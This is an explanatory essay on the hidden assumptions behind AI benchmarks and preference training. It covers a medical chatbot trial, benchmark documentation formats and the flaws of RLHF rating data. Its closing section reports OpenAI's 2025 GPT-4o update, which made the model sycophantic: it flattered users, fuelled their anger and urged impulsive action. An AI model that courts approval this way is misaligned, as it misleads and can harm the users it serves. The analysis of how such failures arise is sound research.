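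A test has construct validity only for a particular claim, which is why a high mark in a law exam doesn't settle whether a model can advise clients. Four kinds of validity matter most for benchmarks:

| Kind | What researchers check | Example: using a law exam to judge a model as a legal adviser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content validity | Whether the tasks cover every important part of the ability | An exam with no questions about interviewing clients misses part of the job |
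| Predictive validity | Whether scores predict later performance | Models with higher marks should go on to give clients better advice |
| Convergent validity | Whether scores agree with other tests of the same ability | Models that do well in the exam should do well in other tests of legal skill |
| Discriminant validity | Whether scores differ from tests of other abilities | The ranking of models should not simply match their ranking in a trivia quiz |

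Researchers can check convergent and discriminant validity using published scores. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) does this for 56 benchmarks, with a method adapted from Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske (1959). The study assigns a concept to each benchmark and compares how the benchmarks rank models. Two benchmarks for the same concept should rank models similarly, and more similarly than two benchmarks for different concepts.

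Discriminant validity is hard to establish for language models because large models tend to be better at nearly everything. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined the statistical methods that psychologists use to infer a few underlying abilities from many test scores. When applied to language models, these methods often infer an "ability" that is a proxy for the model's size. Kearns's alternative method assumes that size influences ability and that ability influences scores. This method fitted results from a public leaderboard better and removed the "ability" that had mostly reflected size.

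*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends that researchers write down how they expect abilities to be related before checking whether the scores fit. For example, reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with social intelligence. But if the models tested vary widely in size, even unrelated abilities will probably correlate, so researchers need to account for size before concluding that a benchmark has failed.

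### From word problems to reasoning

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon, about which somebody then makes a claim. One of their examples is GSM8K, a widely used collection of school maths problems. A typical problem might ask how many pencils Ana has left if she buys three packs of 12 and gives away ten. Each step from the phenomenon to the claim relies on an assumption:

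| Step | In GSM8K | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From phenomenon to task | Word problems stand in for multi-step mathematical reasoning | Models fail these problems because they reason badly, and not because they misread them |
| From task to metric | An answer counts as correct if it exactly matches the right number | A right number indicates sound reasoning, and a wrong one indicates a mistake in reasoning |
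| From metric to claim | The share of correct answers becomes a measure of reasoning ability | The model has not seen the answers before, and would reason equally well about other things |

GSM8K's creators dealt with some of these assumptions. They stated that the difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, although they did not measure how much each contributes. They also gave their own model a calculator so it would not lose marks for arithmetic mistakes. But the calculator is not part of the benchmark, so two teams can get different scores for the same model if only one of them provides a calculator. Bean, Kearns and colleagues suggest letting models answer with an expression, such as 3 × 12 − 10, which the scoring program works out.

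The metric also treats every wrong answer alike. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 200 papers on language and computer vision and found that most of the popular metrics were fairly insensitive to the type of error. It describes the equivalence of different failures as one of the field's implicit assumptions. This assumption does little harm in a test of school maths, where 25 pencils and 25,000 pencils are both wrong. But if the model calculates drug doses, the size and direction of the error matter a great deal.

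The assumption that the questions are new to the model is probably often false. A model's training data may include the benchmark's questions and answers, a problem known as contamination. When researchers tested models on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, scores fell significantly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues still consider GSM8K generally valid for measuring performance on school maths, and object mainly when people treat the scores as evidence about logical reasoning in general. This seems right, because only the broader claim depends on the assumption that reasoning carries over to other subjects.

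Anyone who infers from a low score that a model can't do something is assuming that the test brought out the model's best performance. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes having an ability from displaying it, and cites a philosophical account on which a system has an ability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A model might fail a maths problem because the instruction is awkward, then solve it when a user rephrases the question. The assumption matters especially for tests used to argue that a model lacks dangerous abilities.

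### What benchmark papers report

To find out how often benchmark creators address such assumptions, Bean, Kearns and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then removed off-topic papers, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts checked these by hand, kept 445, and answered a standard set of questions about each.

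Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers. Their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where random answers would score 0 and perfect agreement would score 1. For a yes-or-no question, that means giving the same answer about 76 per cent of the time. This agreement is only moderate, so small differences between the review's percentages mean little, and the figures for questions of judgement are less certain than those for questions of fact.

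The reviewers found that 78.2 per cent of the papers defined the phenomenon they set out to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8 per cent were contested, meaning that the phenomenon, such as "harmlessness", had many possible definitions or no clear one. The rest were widely accepted. A contested definition isn't necessarily a fault. If a paper states which meaning of "harmless" it uses, readers who prefer another meaning know that the score may not answer their question.

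Only 16.0 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose one model gets 82 per cent on a benchmark of 500 questions and another gets 80 per cent. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +7 percentage points, so the lower-scoring model may well be the better one. Anyone who ranks the models by these scores is assuming that the difference isn't due to chance. This is one of the easiest assumptions in AI development to test, and there seems to be no good reason not to test it.

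The reviewers also found that 53.4 per cent of the papers offered some evidence of construct validity. This is weaker than it sounds, because the figure counts justifying an assumption as well as testing it. It includes authors who merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer papers made comparisons that could have revealed a problem: 35.2 per cent compared the benchmark with others for similar phenomena, and 31.2 per cent compared it with a more realistic setting.

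Convenience also influences which questions end up in a benchmark. Of the benchmarks, 38.2 per cent drew on human exams and other existing sources, such as the AIME, an American maths competition. The AIME bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to handle on paper. That reason doesn't apply to testing a model, and a model's AIME score may be poor evidence of how well it handles large numbers.

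The review covers only papers at leading conferences, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which could be better or worse. Bean, Kearns and colleagues turn their findings into a checklist with eight headings, from defining the phenomenon to justifying construct validity, and advise benchmark creators to publish it with an explanation for every item they skip. An explanation is much more useful than the "N/A" that some of Google's teams wrote in their data cards, because readers can judge whether it is sound.

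### People using a medical chatbot

A clinical example shows how much can depend on assumptions like these. Language models now do very well in medical licensing exams, and some people have proposed chatbots as a first point of contact for patients. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this idea in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. ("LLM" stands for large language model. Andrew Bean led both this trial and the review of 445 benchmarks, but they are separate studies.)

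Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. Each participant imagined being the patient, then chose a course of action and named the conditions behind that choice. Three groups had to consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

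When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario, the models' answers included at least one relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. All the groups were about equally good at choosing a course of action.

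Bean, Payne and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted this. They scored the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on licensing exams. The models mostly passed, but in several cases they scored above 80 per cent while users succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, but they did well in different scenarios from real people. So neither the exam questions nor the simulation predicted well what happened when people used the chatbots.

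The researchers collected these data between August and October 2024. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable and may also be better at asking patients for missing details, so the 34.5 per cent figure is weak evidence of how people would do with a current chatbot. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, and somebody who is really ill might be more careful or more confused. The trial is better evidence about the tests than about today's models. It shows that a model can pass an exam without being much help to the people who use it, and that developers can't assume a simulation will reveal this.

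### Splitting the gap between test and use

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the trial's data to estimate how much each assumption contributed to the failure. They started with the conditions of an ordinary benchmark and made them more realistic one step at a time:

| Conditions | Accuracy | Fall in percentage points | Assumption that no longer holds |
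| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A doctor's complete description, in one message | 95% | | |
| A patient's own description, in one message | 83% | 12 | Patients describe their symptoms as doctors would |
| A conversation between patient and model | 64% | 19 | A single question and answer resembles a conversation |
| The patient names the condition afterwards | 34% | 30 | If the model gives the right answer, so will the patient |

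They express the idea as a formula. Let R_B(f) be the error rate of a model f on the benchmark and R_D(f) its error rate in deployment, when people actually use it. The gap is a sum with one term, Γ (gamma), for each assumption a:

R_D(f) − R_B(f) = Σ Γ_a

In the trial, the error rate rose from 5 to 66 per cent, a gap of 61 percentage points made up of 12, 19 and 30.

Raman and colleagues point out that the split depends on the order in which they relax the assumptions. Suppose they had introduced conversations before patients' own descriptions. A doctor's opening message already contains everything the model needs, so further conversation might lower the score by only 5 points. Switching to patients' descriptions would then account for the other 26. The total would still be 31 points, but patients' descriptions would now look like the main problem. The assumptions interact, so how much the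 score drops when one fails depends on whether the others hold.

The order also affects the paper's main conclusion, that better benchmarks can close only about half of the gap. The last step, making the patient responsible for the answer, is measured after all the other losses. It reduces accuracy by 30 points, from 64 to 34 per cent, so roughly 53 per cent of the successes remain. If the same share remained when the model had a doctor's complete description, this step would reduce accuracy from 95 to about 50 per cent. It would then account for about 45 of the 61 points, and better benchmarks would address only about a quarter of the gap. The true figure could be quite different, since people may find it easier to accept a clear answer to a clear question, but "about half" is one of several defensible estimates.

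The 64 per cent is also a little lower than the trial's own figures of 65.7 to 73.2 per cent for conversations in which the models mentioned a relevant condition. None of this matters much if people use the split as Raman and colleagues recommend, as a rough guide to which assumptions to test first.

### Which assumptions a better benchmark can remove

Raman and colleagues divide assumptions into two types according to the data needed to test them. Task assumptions concern whether the benchmark's conversations resemble real ones, so developers can test them using transcripts. The statistical hypothesis is that prompt-response pairs have the same distribution in the benchmark and in deployment. Even if the benchmark passes, someone still has to judge whether the test compared the right features.

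Outcome assumptions concern what happens after the conversation, such as whether patients act on good advice. Testing them requires a behavioural study or a clinical trial. In a 2026 study by Jason Abaluck and colleagues, health workers rated notes written with a model's help more favourably, but the model did not make them any better at deciding which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. No collection of transcripts would have revealed that the health workers' approval was a poor proxy for good decisions.

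The boundary is less clear in the chatbot trial. In their summary for a general audience, *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) attribute the last 30 points to whether patients follow what the model tells them. But a conversation counted as a success if the model mentioned at least one relevant condition, and on average the models suggested 2.21 conditions, of which only 34.0 per cent were correct. A patient could follow this advice and still name the wrong condition. Participants' final answers were correct 38.7 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than the models' suggestions. Part of the 30 points therefore reflects muddled advice, which developers can find in transcripts and fix. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that real assumptions lie on a spectrum between the two types.

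They propose that developers test in stages, starting with the task assumptions, which take few resources to test, and then running a behavioural study only for the outcome assumptions that matter most and lack evidence. Developers can also change the product so that an assumption holds, for example by sending patients reminders to follow the advice. Dewar calls this a shaping action.

The chatbot trial suggests that such studies need not be too expensive. Its 1,298 participants received £2.25 each, or about £3,000 altogether. The doctors' and researchers' time would have cost much more, but the total is probably small compared with the cost of developing a medical chatbot.

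### Two kinds of BenchmarkCard

To help developers find these assumptions before a trial does, Raman and colleagues propose a form called a BenchmarkCard. The benchmark's designers describe their choices once. Anyone thinking of using a model then adds a column about their own setting. This is the card for the chatbot study, slightly shortened:

| Question | Type of assumption | Designers' answer | Does it hold when patients use a chatbot? |
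| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is the intended use? | | Measuring how well models identify conditions and courses of action | Patients use the model as a medical assistant |
| Who created the examples? | Task | Seven doctors with an average of 24 years' experience | No. Patients write their own questions |
| Do the examples contain all the necessary information? | Task | Yes | Partially. Patients may leave things out or get them wrong |
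| Does the model get one message or a conversation? | Task | One message | No. Patients and the model talk back and forth |
| Is the model's output the final decision? | Outcome | Yes | No. Patients decide |
| What outcome do the designers measure? | Outcome | How often the model picks the right answer | No. The real outcome depends on what patients do |

This form is better than most. As in a datasheet, the designers only have to state facts. The last column, which has no equivalent in a datasheet, adds the target, which is the decision to let patients use the chatbot. Each "no" in that column identifies an assumption that the decision relies on and the benchmark does not support.

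One objection is that practitioners already know all this, since anyone can guess that patients write differently from doctors. Raman and colleagues reply that people may know about a difference without knowing whether it matters more than the others. That is true, but the card has only four plain "no" answers, with no indication that one might lower the score by 12 points and another by 30. To measure these effects, a developer needs an experiment like the one in the trial.

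Raman and colleagues also filled in the card after the trial had shown what went wrong, and they say nobody has yet validated the format. A fair test would have developers fill in cards for several planned products, predict the most damaging assumption for each, and compare the predictions with the results of later trials.

*BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) describes an older, unrelated format with the same name. This template has 30 fields covering a benchmark's purpose, data, methods, risks and legal status. It is meant to help people choose between benchmarks, which is difficult because benchmarks with similar aims can test different things. Many claim to measure bias, for example, but one tests whether a model links pronouns to stereotypical jobs and another tests whether it falls back on stereotypes when a question is ambiguous. The template includes useful fields for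 limitations, unsuitable uses and how to interpret scores.

Sokol and colleagues interviewed potential users and asked benchmark authors to check cards that software had drafted from their papers. Both groups responded favourably, which is evidence that the cards are clear and accurate, but not that they reveal assumptions. The template has no field for assumptions, although the accompanying text invites creators to record them when describing risks. A completed card for a medical exam benchmark could correctly list the multiple-choice format and the accuracy metric, but leave readers to notice for themselves that patients don't ask questions in that format.

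### An audit of published scores

Both formats describe benchmarks, but a reader of a system card also needs to know how the developer ran the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that combines information on benchmarks, test runs and models, and uses it to audit what is publicly available. The system covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The abstract reports 101,843 results and 10 interviews that informed the design, while the main text reports 101,955 and 12, but these differences are too small to affect the findings.

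The researchers checked whether each result was reported with the basic settings needed to repeat the test. These include the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. At least one setting was missing for 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. These settings can greatly affect a score. A model that reaches the length limit halfway through a long calculation gets no marks, so its score will reflect the limit as much as its ability.

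Developers' own reports disclosed the least about test settings. For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, the audit had results from both the developer and an outside organisation. The developers' reports contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' reports contained an average of 16.6 per cent. The developers ran the tests, so they must have known the settings, and writing them down would have taken almost no effort.

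The audit also measured how much of a 28-field description was available for each benchmark. The median was 10.7 per cent, or about three fields. This figure needs more caution because the system gets many of its fields from automatically generated cards in the format of Sokol and colleagues, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. The median benchmark therefore probably had no card, and its authors may have explained its purpose and limits in a paper the system didn't process. The figure is good evidence that readers can't find this information in one place, but weaker evidence that nobody wrote it down. Like Croissant's automatic checks, it also doesn't measure quality.

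Only 1.8 per cent of the model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party, so readers usually have to rely on one organisation's report of a score. In 94 of 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5 per cent. Some of these differences may be due to chance, which the threshold does not account for. Others probably arise because several tests share a name. For example, the claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4 per cent on "MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced part of a 500-question version, as run by one company.

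*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers should publish a model's result on every question. Problems such as outdated answers are nearly impossible to detect from a total score. Results for each question would also make comparisons more precise, because researchers could compare two models question by question instead of treating their scores as separate samples. Publishing the questions makes contamination more likely, but developers could release the results with question numbers and keep the text private.

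### Stating a theory of capability

Even with complete records, somebody has to decide how to turn thousands of right and wrong answers into a statement about ability. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that this decision always involves a theory, which evaluators rarely state. The usual practice of averaging corresponds to classical test theory, a model from early twentieth-century psychology:

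φ = θ + ε

Here φ is the observed score, θ is the true score, and ε is random error that averages to zero and is unrelated to ability. Averaging scores across questions also implies that every question is equally informative.

Item response theory, which underlies many modern standardised tests, allows for differences in difficulty. In a simple version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is σ(θ − b), where b is the question's difficulty, θ is now the model's ability, and σ is an S-shaped function that converts any number into a probability. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73 per cent chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27 per cent chance at difficulty 2. It would need an ability of 3 to have a 73 per cent chance at difficulty 2. Two models with the same percentage of correct answers can therefore have very different abilities if they answered different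 questions.

Other theories divide ability into separate skills. Jo and Wilson compared four theories using seven small open models and eight tasks. Averaging and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order, but two skill-based theories produced different scores for social reasoning. The models did badly at recommending films. Under one theory, only poor social reasoning could explain this. The other included a separate skill for knowledge of the world, which could explain part of the poor performance, so the models' social reasoning scores were markedly higher under that theory.

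This shows that a conclusion can depend on an unstated premise, although that matters more for some purposes than others. You could safely use the average to find the best of these models, but to explain why a model fails you need to choose a theory, and you can't tell from the scores alone which one is right. The natural test is to ask the models about films directly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues recommend this kind of check whenever a benchmark requires knowledge that it isn't supposed to measure.

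Jo and Wilson also question the assumption that errors average out. A benchmark usually contains one wording of each question, often written by the same few people, so a model that handles their style poorly will lose marks throughout. Evaluators can generate several wordings and average over them, but this assumes that their wordings resemble those of real users. In the chatbot trial, that assumption changed the score by 12 points.

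The paper ends with a short form called an Evaluation Card, which is unrelated to the audit. Evaluators use it to state what a higher score means, whether the tasks involve distinct skills, which sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed, and whether their conclusion holds under another plausible theory. The last item is the most valuable because it requires a test, while evaluators can answer the others with a statement.

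A quick and roughly right benchmark is enough for a team comparing two versions of its own model overnight, and some researchers would argue that benchmarks, as engineering tools, never have to be more than that. But developers later reuse the same scores in system cards and announcements to support claims about what the model can do. An average that was good enough for choosing a version may not be good enough for those claims.

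### Giving scores an expiry date

A score may also become less informative over time. In *Position: Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims*, Gilda and Gilda (2026) propose labelling every score with the strength of its type of evidence, the tasks and languages it covers, and an expiry date. Ratings by crowd workers might last weeks, a controlled study months, and a mathematical proof indefinitely. An expired result would count as uncertain, not disproved.

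They also want evaluators to justify how they combine scores. Suppose a model gets 0.92 for reasoning, 0.41 for factual accuracy, 0.95 for fluency and 0.88 for coherence. The average is 0.79, which looks respectable, but someone who needs accurate answers should care about the lowest score, 0.41, because fluency can't make up for false answers. On a public leaderboard with 54 models and ten tests, none of the top five models by average score was in the top five when models were ranked by their lowest score.

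That result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the leading models typically scored lowest in translation, where the metric measures how closely the wording matches a reference translation. A score of 0.26 on this scale is not comparable to getting 26 per cent of maths problems right. Ranking models by their lowest score therefore came close to ranking them by translation, and replaced the assumption that all tests matter equally with the assumption that their scales are comparable. The proposal also tends to blur the difference between how well a model performs and how reliable the evidence about it is, since a low score for factual accuracy may be very reliable evidence about a bad model. The recommendation to state and justify the method of combining scores is still sound.

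The case for giving benchmarks expiry dates is mixed. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 popular benchmarks, 29 of which showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together to tell them apart. But age was a poor guide to saturation, which affected 54.5 per cent of the benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9 per cent of those less than two years old. A fixed expiry date would therefore retire some old benchmarks that can still separate the best models, while keeping many new ones that can't.

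It is also unclear what expires. If a developer tested a fixed version of a model in 2024, later contamination can't affect the result, because that version's training had already ended. But an inference from the score may no longer hold, such as that the model is among the best available, or that a newer model with the same score is equally able. Gilda and Gilda leave the rate of decay to future research and admit that teams might rerun a test just to refresh its date.

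A recent benchmark of knowledge about Taiwan shows why one date may not be enough. Its creators chose questions that models available on 24 August 2026 found moderately hard, aiming for scores between 46.9 and 74.6 per cent. Seven weeks later, according to *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), only 29 of the 108 models on the public leaderboard were in that range, and scores ran from 0 to 91.6 per cent. The claim that the questions were moderately hard for leading models no longer held, but the spread of scores was still wide enough to separate good models from bad ones. The creators responded by dating the claim about difficulty and publishing the difficulty of each question, so that anyone can select a harder set for newer models.

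## The assumptions in choosing how a model should behave

There is no answer key for how a chatbot should reply to someone who is furious with their sister, as there is for a school maths benchmark. So developers have to decide what behaviour they want and then train the model to produce it. They mostly rely on people's ratings of the model's answers, written descriptions of the intended behaviour, or both.

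### From ratings to a trained model

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters choose between pairs of answers and developers fit a reward model so that the chosen answers tend to score higher. The main model then answers new prompts, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each step relies on an assumption:

| Step | Assumption | How it could fail |
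| --- | --- | --- |
| Raters compare answers | Raters have a preference, and their choice expresses it | A rater with no opinion clicks on the longer answer |
| Developers fit a reward model | One scale can represent all the raters, including for answers nobody rated | Two groups of raters want opposite things |
| The main model learns to score well | A higher score means a better answer, even for answers unlike those the raters saw | The main model learns a style that the reward model overrates |

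Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the S-shaped function also used in item response theory. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predictions. The scores therefore rank the answers to a prompt without showing whether any of them is good.

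Suppose 60 per cent of raters firmly prefer A and 40 per cent firmly prefer B. The formula fits when r_A − r_B = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The fitted gap is the same if every rater is nearly indifferent and would pick A six times out of ten. We therefore can't use the gap to tell these two cases apart, or to identify the 40 per cent who prefer B in the first. If raters are nearly indifferent, it hardly matters which answer the model gives. But if they are firmly divided, a model that always gives A will give 40 per cent of its users an answer they reject, and it would do better to ask users what they want.

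Training can turn a modest majority into near-uniform behaviour. A common method maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, with β setting the size of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies the original odds of answer A over answer B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β), where r_A and r_B are the answers' scores. If the two answers started out equally likely and A scores about 0.41 higher, the trained model gives A 60 per cent of the time when β is 1 and about 98 per cent of the time when β is 0.1.

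The formula can rank the majority's favourite second when there are three answers. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank the answers A, B, C, the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A, and every pair is compared equally often. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons. B wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, so it wins 70 per cent overall. B therefore gets the highest fitted score, and the formula predicts that A will beat B only about 42 per cent of the time, although the actual figure is 60 per cent.

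Kobalczyk and van der Schaar cite a 2024 result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that explains this. Averaging over hidden differences between raters amounts to a Borda count, a voting system that gives an option a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. Choosing B isn't obviously wrong, since nobody ranks it last. But it is a decision about how to weigh some people's wishes against others', and a developer who uses the formula makes that decision without stating it.

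### Ratings that express no preference

A team could tell whether raters disagree with each other or are indifferent by asking the same people to compare A and B again, because only indifferent raters would often change their answers. Developers rarely collect these repeat comparisons, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that they should, because some ratings may not express any preference.

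The argument starts from research on surveys. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that, on several issues, people who answered the same question months apart gave essentially random answers. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Psychologists later found that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever seems relevant at the time. For example, they choose differently when they hear about a "90% survival rate" than a "10% mortality rate".

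Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had rated nearly the same exchange twice, and in 136 of these the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. The researchers classified 25 of those 44 as "non-attitudes", meaning that the rater had no real preference. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

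The 57 per cent is a share of the inconsistent repeats, so it doesn't mean that most ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depends partly on the subject, because the researchers counted a case as a non-attitude if the exchange gave people nothing to have a view about, as with the greetings. Random ratings of greetings probably do little harm. In 14 other cases there was something to disagree about, such as whether a neutral answer about Kanye West as a role model was balanced or evasive, and the raters may have noticed different sides of the question on different days.

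The results for PluriHarms, a collection of harmfulness ratings for prompts, are more worrying. One person gave a rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. For prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7 per cent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points, although this figure comes from only three pairs of prompts.

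Raters who were more consistent than the median rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the combined ratings too permissive. This may be true, but someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so removing inconsistent raters may partly select strict raters instead of reliable ones. The researchers leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

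### Why imperfect ratings can still be useful

One reply is that preference data can be useful even if it measures preferences imperfectly. Ghafouri and colleagues partly accept this view. They don't want developers to abandon RLHF, and they think people probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Even a person who picks A in only 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn.

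How well the reply works depends on how people choose when they have no preference. Suppose a third of the ratings come from people with no preference between answers A and B, and 70 per cent of the others prefer A. If those with no preference choose at random, A still wins 63 per cent of the comparisons, so the reward model learns the right order but underestimates the gap. If they all choose B because it is longer, A wins only 47 per cent and the reward model learns the wrong order. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would fix neither problem.

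It is therefore useful for a developer to know whether the errors lean in one direction. A team could check this without much effort by showing raters a small number of items twice, swapping the order of the answers, or rewording some prompts. These checks would still miss raters who consistently interpret the question in different ways. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can be consistent, and the team will mistake a vague instruction for a disagreement about values.

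### What raters believe and which prompts they see

A rater's choice may also depend on what they think the system can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who assumes the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If training on that preference produces an imperfect driver, the car may go over the edge.

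Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect people's choices. They showed one group a video of a car driving well and another group a video of a car crashing, while a control group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos, each pair showing a faster car and a more cautious one, both driving legally. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious car more often than people who had seen the good driving. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. After attention checks, the analysis covered 46 people per group and used only the answers they were extremely confident about.

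Accurate beliefs didn't always lead to better training either. In a simulation, an agent learned from artificial raters to cross a grid with cliffs. When half its moves were random, its average score was slightly higher with raters that accounted for this (−7.4) than with raters that assumed it had perfect control (−8.5). But when only a tenth of its moves were random, it did better with raters that wrongly assumed perfect control (3.1 versus 1.5).

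The study involved driving, so it is only weak evidence about chatbots, but the same thing could plausibly happen with them. A rater who believes a chatbot calculates drug doses reliably may prefer an exact dose over advice to ask a pharmacist. Dandekar and colleagues suggest showing raters a representative sample of the system's behaviour before they start. Developers who show only its successes would be manipulating the ratings.

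Kobalczyk and van der Schaar examine a different assumption, that the people who rate one kind of answer have the same preferences as the people who rate another. This often fails when users write their own prompts. Doctors ask more technical questions than other people and may also prefer answers full of jargon. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to favour jargon in answers to technical questions, even when a patient is asking. Statisticians call this confounding, because the rater's profession influences both the question and the choice.

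To see how much damage this could do, the researchers used a public dataset in which people rated some conversations for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained reward models to predict both kinds of judgement, then tested them on mismatched cases, such as a helpfulness rating for a prompt that asks for something harmful. When the training data contained no mismatched cases, every model was right less than 55 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Adding mismatched cases to the training data improved accuracy. The labels for these cases were artificial, so the direction of the effect matters more than the exact numbers.

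Reward models can also fail to distinguish two qualities that usually occur together. In UltraFeedback, a popular dataset, truthful answers tend to follow instructions well, with a correlation of 0.63. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar created artificial preferences that gave instruction-following three times the weight of truthfulness, and trained a reward model on data with a correlation of 0.6. Its accuracy fell from 67.8 per cent on similar data to 59.7 per cent on data in which the two qualities tended not to occur together. The correlation explains only part of this 8.1-point fall, because a model trained on data with no correlation lost 4.8 points in the same test.

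They recommend that developers design the comparisons instead of collecting whatever users happen to provide. For example, developers could assign prompts to raters at random, ask raters for their reasons, or write answers that are truthful but ignore the instructions. This is more expensive than adding a thumbs-up button to a chatbot, but it tests assumptions that the button doesn't.

### The GPT-4o update

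In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the decision.

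OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Using the ratings was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI assumed that they would also be beneficial together. It believes that the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

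Before the launch, OpenAI had the following evidence:

| Source | What it indicated | How OpenAI used it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests on fixed sets of prompts | The model's behaviour generally looked good | As support for launching |
| A trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new model | As the main reason to launch |
| Expert testers who talked to the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off | It considered their doubts but overruled them |
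| Tests for sycophancy | Nothing, because the launch process didn't include any | |

The decision to launch depended on the assumption that users' approval in a short trial showed that the model was good for them. The trial couldn't test this assumption because it measured thumbs-up ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use, which are close to what the new reward signal encouraged. A model trained to win approval will do well on such measures. Checking the health-cost software's predictions against real costs had the same weakness.

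OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, but the company had no test for it that could stop a launch. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

The testers' doubts were vague. Some were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, so it wasn't absurd to trust the favourable numbers instead. But these testers knew the intended behaviour well and had spent a lot of time with the model. Like Nguyen's paediatrician, they could notice a problem before they could describe it, so their unease was evidence about something the numbers didn't cover.

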